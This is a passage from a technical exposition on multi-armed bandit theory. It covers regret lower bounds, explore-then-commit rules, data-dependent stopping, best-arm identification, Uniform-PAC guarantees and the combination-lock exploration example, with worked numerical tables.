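With Δ = 0.1, 50 plays of arm 2 give a divergence of 1, so the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.18. The bound falls to 0.1 after about 81 plays. The table compares the bound with the total error of the best possible test on a fixed number of plays, which checks whether arm 2's observed average is above 0.

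| Plays of arm 2 | KL divergence | Lower bound on the sum of errors | Sum of errors for the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 81 | 1.62 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 271 | 5.42 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

The inequality therefore underestimates how many plays the rule needs. An agent that fixes the number of plays in advance needs 271 to bring the sum down to 0.1. An agent that stops as soon as the evidence is clear can use fewer on average, but its average can't fall below about 81. Garivier and colleagues use a sharper inequality, in which the total divergence must be at least the divergence between two Bernoulli distributions whose means are the probabilities of A in the two worlds. If each error has a probability of 0.05, this raises the minimum to about 132 plays.

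### Regret over the two worlds

Now let A be the event that the rule plays arm 2 in more than half of the T rounds. In world 1 this loses more than TΔ/2. In world 2 the rule loses at least TΔ/2 if A does not happen, because it then plays arm 1 at least half the time. Writing R₁ and R₂ for the expected regret in the two worlds,

R₁ + R₂ ≥ (TΔ/2) × [P₁(A) + P₂(not A)] ≥ (TΔ/4) × exp(−2Δ² × E₁[N(2)])

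Suppose that Δ is 0.1 and a rule plays arm 2 an average of 50 times in world 1, so its regret there is 5. Over 10,000 rounds, its regrets in the two worlds sum to at least 92, so its regret in world 2 is at least 87. Over a million rounds, with the same average of 50 plays in world 1, the sum is at least 9,197 and the regret in world 2 is at least 9,192.

More generally, if the expected number of tests in world 1 stays bounded as the horizon grows, regret stays bounded in world 1 but grows linearly in world 2, however the rule analyses the test results. Someone who ran the rule only in world 1 would see it perform very well.

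More testing lowers regret in world 2 but raises it in world 1, where each test adds Δ. The larger of the two regrets is at least half their sum, so it is at least (TΔ/8) × exp(−2Δ² × E₁[N(2)]). It is also at least Δ × E₁[N(2)], the regret in world 1. The table shows where these two lower bounds are equal for Δ = 0.1.

| Horizon | Plays of arm 2 in world 1 where the limits meet | Regret that every rule has in at least one world |
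|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 118 | about 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 301 | about 30 |
| 100,000,000 | 506 | about 51 |

These limits apply even to a rule designed for exactly these two worlds, with Δ known in advance. Multiplying the horizon by 100 adds about 20 to the unavoidable regret. This growth is logarithmic because the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with more testing, which is also why Banihashem and colleagues' agents had to widen their confidence intervals with log T.

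### The minimum number of tests

A rule that doesn't know Δ must also guard against worlds other than world 2. The hardest one to rule out is a world where arm 2 is only just better than arm 1. Arm 2's average then differs from its average in world 1 by barely more than Δ, compared with 2Δ in world 2, so each play of arm 2 provides about Δ²/2 of evidence, a quarter as much.

Lai and Robbins (1985) worked out how much testing this requires in the long run. They considered rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in every environment of a class. Lattimore and Szepesvári call such rules consistent. This condition excludes rules such as "always play arm 1".

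Suppose a rule plays the worse arm f × 2 log(T)/Δ² times on average, for some number f. The divergence from the nearby alternative is about f × log T, so the exponential factor in the bound is about T^(−f). The sum of the two regrets is then at least of order T^(1−f). (Moving the alternative closer to arm 1 makes each mistake cheaper, but this changes only a constant factor.) If f is below 1, the sum grows like a positive power of T, which consistency forbids. Over long horizons, a consistent rule must therefore play the worse arm at least about

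2 log(T)/Δ²

times. With Δ = 0.1 this is about 1,840 plays in 10,000 rounds and 2,760 in a million. Each tenfold increase in the horizon adds 460. Since each play loses Δ, the regret is at least about 2 log(T)/Δ. Halving the gap quadruples the required number of plays and doubles the regret.

The same calculation gives the regret of rules that test less than required. A rule that does half the required testing has regret of order √T in some nearby environment, and one that does a tenth has regret of order T^0.9. If the number of tests doesn't grow with T, the fraction f of the required testing that the rule does shrinks to zero, and the regret is linear.

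For other kinds of reward, the minimum number of plays is log(T)/d, where d is the smallest KL divergence from the worse arm's reward distribution to any distribution in the class with a higher average than the best arm's. If a Bernoulli arm has an average of 0.5 and the best arm has 0.6, d is 0.0204 and the worse arm needs about 49 log T plays. For many reward classes, including normal rewards with known variance and Bernoulli rewards, some algorithms match this minimum in the long run, so the bound can't be improved.

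### How long the long run is

The Lai–Robbins minimum can be misleading at realistic horizons. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data, on six Bernoulli arms with averages of 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005. Its regret grew almost linearly at first and stayed below the Lai–Robbins minimum until the horizon was extremely long.

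For these arms, the formula requires about 1,100 × log T plays of the five worse arms combined. Over 5,000 rounds, that would be more than 9,000 plays, which is more than the number of rounds available.

Garivier and colleagues distinguish three phases. At first the agent has too little data to tell the arms apart and plays them all about equally often. Then the differences begin to show. Regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase, which applications with many arms may never reach. For the first phase, they considered any rule that plays the best arm at least as often as random choice does. They proved that such a rule must play each worse arm at least T/(2K) times, where K is the number of arms, as long as T is at most 1/(8d). For the arm with an average of 0.04, this covers the first 110 rounds.

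Lattimore and Szepesvári also prove a bound for finite horizons. It applies to rules whose regret is at most a constant multiple of a power of T in every environment made by raising the worse arm's average to as much as Δ above the best arm's. If the limit on regret is √T and Δ is 0.1, the rule must play the worse arm at least 160 times on average in a million rounds. This is far below 2,760, partly because the condition allows rules that do much worse than consistent ones, and partly because the constants still matter at this horizon.

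### Hiding the best arm among many

More arms make the problem harder, because a rule has to divide its tests between them. Suppose that arm 1 averages Δ and the other K − 1 arms average 0. The other arms share at most T plays, so at least one of them gets no more than T/(K − 1) on average. Now raise the average of the least-played arm to 2Δ. It becomes the best arm, and only its own plays can reveal the change. Each provides 2Δ² as before, so

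R₁ + R₂ ≥ (TΔ/4) × exp(−2Δ²T/(K − 1))

where R₁ is the regret before the change and R₂ the regret after it.

We can still choose the gap Δ to make the lower bound on regret large. With 101 arms and a million rounds, the least-played arm gets at most 10,000 plays. If Δ is 0.001, the bound is 245, because each mistake loses little reward. If Δ is 0.02, the bound is below 2, because 10,000 plays are plenty to detect the better arm. An intermediate gap of 0.005 gives a bound of 758.

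In general, a gap of ½√((K − 1)/T) causes the most regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári use it to show that every rule has regret of at least √((K − 1)T)/27 in some environment, provided T is at least K − 1. Over a million rounds, this bound is about 370 with 101 arms and 37 with two. Foster and Rakhlin prove the same √(KT) rate and show that the standard optimistic algorithm, UCB, comes within a logarithmic factor of it. The MOSS algorithm matches the rate up to a constant.

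If there are more arms than rounds, no agent can try them all. Suppose there are 50 rounds and 100 arms, one of which averages 1 while the others average 0, and the best arm is equally likely to be any of the 100. Even if a single play were enough to recognise the best arm, an agent that tries a new arm each round has only a one in two chance of finding it. The expected regret is at least 37, out of a possible 50.

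A worst-case regret of order √T is consistent with the logarithmic regret of the previous sections. The logarithmic bound holds for a fixed environment as the horizon grows, while the √(KT) bound uses a different environment for each horizon, with a gap that shrinks as T grows. With two arms and a million rounds, the hardest gap is 0.0005. The formula 2 log(T)/Δ would give a regret of about 55,000, but even an agent that always played the worse arm would have a regret of only 500.

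### The rule comes first

Every rule that explores too little fails in some environment, but which environment depends on the rule. No single environment makes all of them fail, because a rule that always plays the arm that happens to be best in that environment has no regret there.

Lattimore and Szepesvári describe this as a game. One player proposes a rule. The opponent studies it, then chooses the environment that gives it the most regret. The outcome when both play as well as possible is called the minimax regret:

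minimum over rules of (maximum over environments of regret)

If the opponent had to move first, the outcome would be zero. The order also determines whether the number of arms matters. If the opponent had to say in advance which arm it might raise, the rule could test only that one. Foster and Rakhlin point out that the number of arms appears in the bound only because the opponent looks for the arm that the rule neglects.

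Choosing the best arm at random can also make any rule fail, even without an opponent who can inspect the rule. Chen and colleagues use a family of Bernoulli bandits with at least three arms, in which each arm is the best one in exactly one bandit. They choose one of these bandits at random, whatever the rule. Until the number of rounds passes a threshold proportional to the number of arms, the rule's next play has at least a one in three chance of being a wrong arm. This chance is an average over the family, so every rule does at least this badly in at least one of its bandits.

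### When there is no alternative

Every bound in this section depends on an alternative environment that could be the true one, so the bound no longer holds if the agent knows enough to rule out the alternatives. If the agent in world 1 knows that the best arm averages 0, for example, then arm 2 can be better only if arm 1 averages less than 0, and playing arm 1 will reveal whether it does. Garivier and colleagues cite results showing that regret can stay bounded in this case. Knowing the gap between the arms is less useful. Worlds 1 and 2 have the same gap, so knowing it doesn't rule out world 2, and regret still grows logarithmically.

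The bound can also disappear when the arms are linked, as when two arms' averages always add up to 1. If the rewards are normal with variance 1 and the two possible environments have averages (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), each play of either arm adds 0.005 to the divergence between the environments. After 2,000 rounds the divergence is 10, whichever arms the agent plays.

The kind of noise also matters. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of arms whose reward is either 1 above or 1 below the mean, with equal probability. The agent knows an arm's mean exactly once it has seen two different rewards from that arm, which takes three plays on average. Some rule therefore has a regret of at most three times the sum of the gaps, however long the horizon.

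### Worst cases and typical cases

Bounds for carefully chosen environments don't determine how a rule performs in others. Garivier and colleagues distinguish bounds for well-chosen, difficult problems, such as the √(KT) bound, from bounds that hold for every reasonable strategy in every problem, such as the Lai–Robbins bound. A rule can therefore have linear regret in some environment and still do well on most of the problems it is used for, as greedy algorithms did on the 524 datasets.

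A rule can have linear regret in an environment even if most of its runs go well. For example, the rule with 50 tests loses 9,192 in world 2, and this loss could come from the 9% of runs in which it never leaves arm 1.

The rule with the smallest worst-case regret is not always the best one to use. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that in classical statistics, minimising the worst case often makes performance equally good on every problem. In practice, people usually want low regret on easy problems and will accept more on hard ones. Problems are easy when the gaps are large enough that a few tests identify the best action, or so small that mistakes add little regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári prefer a rule that comes close to the minimax regret and does much better on easy problems.

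## How long to explore before committing

Explore-then-commit rules show most clearly how stopping exploration too soon increases regret, because their regret has an exact formula when there are two arms and rewards are normally distributed. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, the statistician Francis Anscombe had largely solved this case by 1963, with medical trials in mind. In *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) use the same case to find the least regret any such rule can have.

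The agent plays each arm n times, then plays the arm with the higher observed average for the remaining T − 2n rounds. Testing costs nΔ, because half of the test plays go to the worse arm. If the worse arm wins the test, the agent also loses Δ in every remaining round. The regret is therefore

R(T) = Δ × [n + (T − 2n) × P(wrong)]

With rewards of variance 1, the difference between the two observed averages is normally distributed around Δ with variance 2/n. The agent commits to the wrong arm when this difference falls below zero, which has probability

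P(wrong) = Φ(−Δ√(n/2))

Suppose the horizon is a million rounds and the gap is 0.2. With 138 tests per arm, Δ√(n/2) is 0.2 × √69 = 1.66, so the chance of committing to the worse arm is Φ(−1.66), or about 0.0483. Testing adds 0.2 × 138 = 28 to the expected regret, and wrong commitments add 0.2 × 999,724 × 0.0483, or about 9,660. With 700 tests per arm, Δ√(n/2) is 3.74 and the chance of a wrong commitment is 0.000091. Testing then adds 140 and wrong commitments add only 18.

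| Tests per arm | Chance of committing to the worse arm | Loss from testing | Expected loss from mistakes | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | 4.8% | 28 | 9,660 | 9,690 |
| 300 | 0.72% | 60 | 1,430 | 1,490 |
| 500 | 0.078% | 100 | 156 | 256 |
| 700 | 0.0091% | 140 | 18 | 158 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004% | 200 | 1 | 201 |
| 2,000 | under 0.0001% | 400 | 0 | 400 |

Regret is lowest at 698 tests per arm. Running 300 more tests than that adds about 40 to the regret, while running 560 fewer adds more than 9,500. The regret from testing grows linearly, but the chance of committing to the wrong arm falls roughly like exp(−nΔ²/4), where n is the number of tests per arm and Δ is the gap between the arms' average rewards. When n is small, each test removed therefore multiplies the expected loss from a wrong choice.

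Garivier and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the test is too short. The relevant length is 4 log(T)/Δ², which is 1,382 in the example. If n is at most (1 − ε) times this length, for some ε above 0, then

R(T) ≥ (1 − 2/(nΔ²)) × (1 − 8 log(T)/(Δ²T)) × ΔT^ε / (2√(π log T))

A test of 138 plays is a tenth of 1,382, so ε is 0.9. The lower bound on regret is then 2,400, well below the true regret of 9,690, but the bound grows almost as fast as T. A fixed test that is too short has regret of order T^0.9 in the agent's actual environment, whereas the rule in the previous section that did a tenth of the required testing had regret of that order in some nearby environment.

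The formula 4 log(T)/Δ² approximates the best length only when T is very large, and 698 is about half the value it gives. Over 10^12 rounds, the best length is about 2,030 and the formula gives 2,760, so the ratio of the two approaches 1 very slowly.

### When the gap is unknown

The agent can choose 698 tests per arm only if it knows the gap, because the best number of tests depends on it. With a gap of 1, the best number is about 40 per arm, which gives a regret of 44. With a gap of 0.05, it is about 7,100 per arm, which gives a regret of 426. An agent that always runs 700 tests per arm has a regret of 700 in the first case and 8,760 in the second.

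An exploration length that grows slightly faster than log T, such as (log T)², is eventually long enough for every gap. But with a gap of 0.2, log T must exceed 100, which takes about 10^43 rounds. Over a million rounds, this rule tests each arm 191 times and has a regret in the thousands.

The usual alternative is to choose the length that does least badly over all gaps, say all gaps up to 1. Two losses then compete:

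- The test itself can cost up to n, when the gap is 1.
- Mistakes cost most when the gap is about 1.06/√n. Smaller gaps make each mistake cheap, and larger ones make mistakes rare. At this gap the expected loss is about 0.24 × T/√n.

Longer tests increase the loss from testing and reduce the loss from committing to the wrong arm. The two losses are equal when n^(3/2) = 0.24 × T, where n is the number of tests per arm and T is the number of rounds. So n must grow like T^(2/3), and the worst-case regret grows at the same rate. Over a million rounds, this gives about 3,900 tests per arm and a worst-case regret of about 3,900. If the gap between the arms is 0.2, the agent then loses 780, five times as much as it would with the best test length for that gap.

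For K arms with rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins derives a regret of order T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3) for explore-then-commit by the same balancing. He gets the same rate from ε-greedy with an exploration rate that decreases like t^(−1/3), which doesn't require knowing the horizon. He says the rate is poor because neither rule changes its exploration in response to the rewards.

### Letting the data end the test

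Garivier and colleagues give a stopping rule that needs only the horizon:

1. Play each arm once.
2. After n plays of each arm, compute the difference D between the two observed averages.
3. If D, ignoring its sign, is smaller than √(4 log(T/(2n))/n), play each arm once more and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, play the arm with the higher average for the rest of the horizon.

Over a million rounds, the threshold is 7.2 after one play of each arm, 0.58 after a hundred, 0.2 after about 660 and 0.05 after about 6,860. The test tends to end around the time the threshold reaches the true gap, although with a gap of 0.2 a single run can easily end a few hundred plays earlier or later. These lengths are close to the best fixed lengths, which are 698 for a gap of 0.2 and 7,100 for a gap of 0.05, and the agent finds them without knowing the gap.

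Squaring both sides gives the same rule in terms of evidence. The agent stops when

n × D²/4 ≥ log(T/(2n))

The left side measures the evidence against the nearest alternative environment, where the arms are tied halfway between their observed averages. Each arm's average is D/2 away from this midpoint, so each of the 2n plays contributes (D/2)²/2 = D²/8. The right side is the evidence that corresponds to an error probability of 2n/T, so the rule allows a higher error probability the longer the test lasts. This is reasonable because a test that is still undecided after many plays suggests a small gap, and a mistake then adds little regret per play. With this relaxation, the regret is at most 32√T + 2Δ for every gap Δ, which is a better rate than T^(2/3).

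Slivkins gets a similar rate with the confidence-interval rule from the first section, for rewards between 0 and 1 and intervals that extend √(2 log(T)/n) on either side of the observed average. With a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, the agent must play each arm about 2,760 times before it drops the worse one.

If two arms' confidence intervals still overlap after n plays of each, and both contain the true averages, those averages differ by at most four times √(2 log(T)/n). An agent still testing both arms late in the horizon therefore loses little per round. Slivkins shows that the regret can be bounded using only the fact that an arm with many plays cannot be much worse than the best arm. With K arms, if the agent keeps cycling through those it has not eliminated, the bound is of order √(KT log T), and for fixed gaps it is logarithmic in T.

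### Why repeated checks stop too soon

A stopping rule checks the data repeatedly, and each check is another chance for noise to end the test. Suppose two arms are equally good, and a single significance test would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If the experimenter checks at five evenly spaced moments and stops at the first significant result, the error rate is 14%. With ten checks it is 19%, and with a hundred it is 37%. With unlimited checks a false result is certain, because the running average after n samples strays from the true mean by about √(2 log log n) standard errors infinitely often, and this eventually exceeds any fixed significance threshold.

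*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that an ordinary p-value assumes a sample size fixed in advance, but if someone stops at the first significant result, the sample size depends on the data. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates a survey in which people choose between two profiles whose attributes have no effect on the choice. Checking for significance after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, raised the rate of false findings far above the intended 5%. A corrected test kept the rate below 5% throughout.

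In a bandit, an agent that commits too early can get stuck on the worse arm permanently. Suppose the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.2 and the agent commits as soon as the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the usual 5% margin. After one play of each arm, this margin is 2.77. The worse arm leads by that much in 1.8% of runs, and the agent then plays it for the rest of the million rounds. This first check alone adds about 3,560 to the expected regret. With the threshold of 7.2, the chance of the same mistake is below one in ten million.

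One way to correct for repeated checks is to divide the permitted error probability δ among them. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the n-th check an error probability of δ/(n(n + 1)), so the checks get δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on, and the total never exceeds δ however long the test lasts. This adds log(n(n + 1)) to the required evidence, or about 13 after 700 plays. A sharper analysis replaces this with a term of order log log n, and log log 700 is about 1.9.

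*Always Valid Inference* (2015) builds such corrections into p-values for companies that compare two versions of a web page, so their staff can keep watching the same dashboard and stop whenever they like. *Exploration in the Limit* (2026) uses another safeguard for long experiments with small gaps or strict error limits. It sets a burn-in time, which is a minimum number of samples before the rule may stop.

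### The price of irrevocable commitment

In the long run, the regret of a good rule on two normal arms approaches C × log(T)/Δ for some constant C. Garivier and colleagues found the smallest possible C for three kinds of rule. Two of them play the arms equally often until they commit, while the third, a fully sequential rule, may return to either arm at any time.

| Kind of rule | C if the agent knows the gap | C if it does not |
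|---|---|---|
| Fixed test length, then commit | 4 | none: regret cannot be logarithmic |
| Stop when the data are clear, then commit | 1 | 4 |
| Fully sequential | 1/2 | 2 |

Data-dependent stopping helps because a fixed-length test must be long enough for its unlucky runs. If the agent knows that the gap is 0.2, it can track one arm's lead in total reward and stop when the lead reaches log(TΔ²)/Δ = 53. The lead grows by 0.2 per pair of plays on average, so the test takes about 265 pairs, compared with 698 for the best fixed length. The chance of committing to the worse arm is at most 1 in 40,000, and the regret is just under 60, compared with 158.

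The last two rows differ by a factor of two, whether or not the agent knows the gap. With an unknown gap, the doubling comes from the alternative environments that each rule has to exclude. In one such environment, both averages have moved just past their midpoint, so the other arm is slightly better. Each average has shifted by only Δ/2, so a pair of plays provides Δ²/4 of evidence against it. To limit mistakes to about one run in T, the agent needs log T of evidence, which takes 4 log(T)/Δ² pairs.

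A fully sequential agent gets part of this evidence without extra exploration, because it plays the better arm in nearly every round and would eventually notice if that arm's average were lower by Δ/2. It then only has to rule out alternatives that leave the better arm unchanged, which takes the Lai–Robbins minimum of 2 log(T)/Δ² plays of the worse arm. The sequential agent is comparing an uncertain average with one it knows almost exactly, while the committing agent has to compare two uncertain averages.

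The constants describe very long horizons. For the stopping rule with the shrinking threshold, the proven bound at a million rounds and a gap of 0.2 is about 6,100, because its lower-order terms are large. Garivier and colleagues therefore also ran simulations with this gap, at horizons of up to 50,000 rounds and with 400,000 runs per estimate. They measured how fast regret grew with log T:

| Rule | Constant in theory | Constant in simulation |
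|---|---|---|
| Best fixed length, gap known | 4 | 3.65 |
| Shrinking threshold, gap unknown | 4 | 2.98 |
| Fully sequential (UCB), gap unknown | 2 | 1.59 |
| Running lead, gap known | 1 | 1.03 |
| Fully sequential, gap known | 1/2 | 0.77 |

Over short horizons, however, the shrinking threshold did very well. The other rules overtook it only when TΔ² was much larger than 10, which for this gap means well over 250 rounds.

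The doubling depends on testing both arms equally before committing. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) avoids it with an algorithm that has more than two stages and reaches the optimal constant of 2. *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification* (Zhang and Ying, 2023) reaches the same constant with a single commitment. Its agent explores with an optimistic algorithm, which plays the better arm far more often than the worse one, and commits once one arm has slightly more than log T times as many plays as any other. By then the agent has an accurate estimate of the leading arm's average, as a fully sequential agent would.

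With a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, this commitment comes after roughly 5,500 rounds. If the agent knows a lower limit on the gap, it can set the commitment time in advance, at a multiple of log T. In Zhang and Ying's experiments, this version had over 20% less regret than the standard UCB algorithm, which never stops exploring. An agent can commit for good without doing worse in the long run, as long as its exploration already favours the better arm.

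### Guarantees that hold with probability 1 − δ

Sometimes the final choice matters more than the rewards along the way, as when a laboratory picks one compound to develop. Best-arm identification is the problem of finding the arm with the highest average reward in as few plays as possible. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (2025) traces it to Robert Bechhofer's work on ranking and selection in the 1950s. In the fixed-confidence version, the experimenter sets an error probability δ. The algorithm must decide when to stop and name the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the arms' averages are.

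Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, determined how many plays this takes. For two normal arms with variance 1, the expected total when δ is small is about

(8/Δ²) × log(1/δ)

Each play of either arm provides Δ²/8 of evidence against the alternative that both arms have the same mean, midway between their true means. The total evidence has to reach about log(1/δ), which takes about 8 log(1/δ)/Δ² plays.

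An agent can use such a test as the exploration phase of an explore-then-commit rule. In up to a fraction δ of runs, it then commits to the worse arm and loses Δ in every later round. The expected loss from these errors can be as large as δΔT, which keeps growing with T. The table shows both losses for a gap of 0.2.

| δ | Expected plays, both arms | Loss from testing | Loss from errors, up to, 1 million rounds | Loss from errors, up to, 100 million rounds |
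|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 599 | 60 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 921 | 92 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,382 | 138 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,842 | 184 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 0.000001 | 2,763 | 276 | 0.2 | 20 |

The 5% error rate commonly used in science is far too high here. The best δ is about 0.0001 over a million rounds and a hundred times smaller over a hundred million. In general, the best δ is 4/(TΔ²), so it must shrink in proportion to 1/T to keep the loss from errors bounded. Each tenfold reduction in δ adds only 46 to the loss from testing. Garivier and colleagues set δ to 1/T, which doesn't require knowing the gap and gives the long-run regret of 4 log(T)/Δ in the earlier table.

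An agent that doesn't know its horizon cannot set δ to 1/T. One solution is the doubling trick, which Lattimore and Szepesvári describe. The agent runs the rule for an assumed horizon and, if the problem continues, restarts with a horizon twice as long. Each restart begins a new exploration phase, so exploration never stops permanently.

### Track-and-Stop

With more than two arms, the agent also has to decide how to divide the tests. For each possible division, Garivier and Kaufmann find the alternative environment that would be hardest to rule out, then choose the division that provides the most evidence against its hardest alternative. For Bernoulli arms with averages of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the best proportions are about 39%, 42% and 19%, so the second-best arm needs more tests than the best one.

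These proportions depend on the true averages, which the agent doesn't know. The Track-and-Stop algorithm substitutes the observed averages, recomputes the proportions as data arrive, and plays the arm that is furthest behind its share. It stops once the evidence against every alternative environment exceeds a threshold of roughly log(1/δ) plus a correction for repeated checks. As δ goes to zero, the algorithm's expected number of plays matches the theoretical minimum.

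Without a safeguard, Track-and-Stop would have the same weakness as the greedy algorithm, and Garivier and Kaufmann observed such failures in theory and in simulations. The algorithm therefore uses forced exploration, in which the agent plays any arm that has fewer than about √t plays after t rounds, regardless of the computed proportions. After 10,000 rounds, every arm has at least about 100 plays. Lattimore and Szepesvári are uneasy about forced exploration because the proof works just as well with other powers of t, and they know of no principled way to choose the amount.

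Forcing the agent to play every arm may not be enough if an arm's result depends on something that happens after the choice. *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) covers the case where an action changes an intermediate variable, which then affects the outcome. If an arm rarely produces some value of that variable, the agent can play the arm often and still know little about its results for that value. The paper's adapted algorithm therefore keeps collecting data on every combination of arm and intermediate value.

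*Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) covers a related problem in which the agent receives more information after it acts and must learn the distribution of that information. A version of Track-and-Stop again matches the minimum for small δ. Its stopping test assesses all the uncertain quantities together, because testing each separately would double the threshold.

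Track-and-Stop can also serve as the testing phase of an explore-then-commit rule. Garivier and colleagues calculated that, for K normal arms where all the worse arms have the same gap, the resulting regret is at most 1 + 1/√(K − 1) times the Lai–Robbins minimum. This factor is 2 for two arms, 1.5 for five and 1.1 for 101. With 101 arms, the best arm receives ten times as many tests as each of the others, so the agent knows its average well by the time it commits. The factor probably stays near 2 if two arms are much better than the rest, but this is a conjecture.

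Stopping thresholds are conservative in practice. In *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026), each arm is a trained AI model and each play scores it on one randomly drawn test question. Of the 19,999 runs that stopped, one picked the wrong model, and that run had a permitted error probability of 10%. Conservative thresholds require extra plays, and the average number can be a poor guide to how many a single run needs. On one problem, Track-and-Stop's stopping time had a heavy tail, so a few runs lasted far longer than the rest.

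### When there is nothing to find

If two arms are exactly tied for best, no fixed-confidence rule can be relied on to stop. Lattimore and Szepesvári explain that the data can never rule out that one is slightly better. They question how practical it is to identify the exact best arm, since one that is almost as good is usually enough.

An agent can avoid this problem by fixing the number of plays instead of the error probability. One method is sequential halving, which splits the budget equally among several phases and drops the worse half of the arms after each. With eight arms and 2,400 plays, each arm gets 100 plays in the first phase, the best four get 200 each in the second, and the best two get 400 each in the third. The agent always stops on time, but its chance of error depends on the gaps between the arms' mean rewards, which it doesn't know. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed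 Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) shows that, up to logarithmic factors, identifying the best arm with a fixed budget is no harder than doing so with a fixed error probability.

The agent can also look for a policy that is good enough. In *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, Li and Cheung (2026) give the agent a target, such as the recovery rate under the standard treatment, and it must find a policy that reaches the target or report that none exists. If the best policy exceeds the target by a margin m and each episode has H steps, the part of the expected number of episodes that depends on δ is of order (H²/m²) × log(1/δ). This part does not grow with the number of states and actions, because the agent doesn't have to compare the good policies with each other. Ties are still a problem, because the expected stopping time is infinite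 when the best policy exactly equals the target.

### PAC guarantees and regret

In reinforcement learning, guarantees that hold with probability 1 − δ are usually PAC ("probably approximately correct"). *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) defines PAC by counting mistakes, which are episodes where the agent's policy falls short of the best one by more than ε. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit no matter how many episodes it runs.

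The guarantee doesn't limit losses smaller than ε. An agent that loses ε/2 in every episode forever can satisfy it, and Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms behave like this, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best. Suppose the limit on mistakes is C/ε² and an episode's loss is at most 1. Regret can then be as large as C/ε² + εT. This bound is smallest when ε is of order T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). This is the same rate as a fixed-length test, and for a similar reason: the agent chooses its accuracy before seeing any data.

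Dann and colleagues proved that, for small enough ε, no algorithm can have both a PAC limit and sublinear expected regret on all two-armed Bernoulli bandits. The proof is the two-world argument from the previous section. If an agent limits its plays of the worse arm, it may also stop playing that arm for good in a world where the arm is the better one.

Their proposal, Uniform-PAC, requires the limit on mistakes to hold at every level ε at once, again with probability 1 − δ. The agent can no longer settle for a policy that is merely close to the best. With probability at least 1 − δ, its losses shrink to zero. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the resulting regret as the sum, over all levels, of the smaller of T and the limit on mistakes:

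R(T) ≤ constant × ∫ min(T, C/ε²) dε

The integral is at most 2√(CT), where T is the number of episodes. If C is 100, the total loss is at most 20,000 over a million episodes and 200,000 over a hundred million. An agent that stops learning at ε = 0.1 may lose up to 110,000 over a million episodes and about 10 million over a hundred million.

Dann and colleagues met this standard by changing the confidence intervals. In the usual optimistic algorithms, the width is proportional to √(log(T)/n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action and T is the number of episodes so far. As T grows, the interval of a neglected action slowly widens until the agent tries it again, so the agent makes infinitely many mistakes. In their algorithm, UBEV, the width is of order √(log log(n)/n), where the log log term is just enough to account for checking the interval an unlimited number of times.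 This width depends only on the action's own data, so it does not grow while the action goes untried, and the agent can abandon a bad action permanently. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) extends the approach to problems with too many states for a separate estimate of each.

Uniform-PAC removes the fixed ε but keeps the fixed δ. Its regret bound holds only with probability 1 − δ, and in the remaining runs the agent may have abandoned the best action for good. The impossibility result shows that any algorithm that limits its total number of mistakes must carry this risk. In a medical example from Dann and colleagues, an algorithm with optimal regret may still give the worst treatment to infinitely many patients, though more and more rarely. A Uniform-PAC algorithm will very probably give it to a limited number, but with a small probability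 it may give an inferior treatment to every later patient.

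## Rewards hidden behind long sequences of actions

An agent that moves at random through an MDP may almost never reach the states where the most valuable actions are available. It can try every action thousands of times in the states it does reach and still miss the best policy.

### The combination lock

The standard example is the combination lock, which *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces back at least to Koenig and Simmons. In the version used here, an episode has up to 20 steps, with two actions at each step. The right action leads to the next step, and the wrong one ends the episode. Which action is right varies from step to step but stays the same in every episode. Twenty right choices in a row give a reward of 1. A wrong choice at the first step gives 0.1, and a wrong choice at any later step gives nothing.

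An agent that chooses at random opens the lock with probability 1/2^20, or about once in a million episodes on average. In 10,000 random episodes it tries each action at the first step about 5,000 times, far more than it needs to compare them. But it reaches the tenth step only about 20 times and will probably never reach the sixteenth.

An agent that remembers which actions ended an episode does much better. It learns the right action at one more step from each failure, so it fails at most 20 times and opens the lock by the 21st episode. Its first guess at each step has a half chance of being right, so it needs 11 episodes on average.

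| Steps in the lock | Random play, average episodes | With memory, average | With memory, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 11 | 21 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 16 | 31 |
| 50 | 1.1 million billion | 26 | 51 |

Foster and Rakhlin use the lock to show that ε-greedy exploration, which is merely slow in bandits, can be disastrous in an MDP, because a rule that doesn't adapt its exploration has to guess all the right actions in a single episode. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* considers Q-learning on a lock without the small reward, with value estimates that start at zero. Every failed episode gives zero reward, which matches the estimates, so they don't change until the agent happens on the whole correct sequence.

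### Why the small reward makes an early stop permanent

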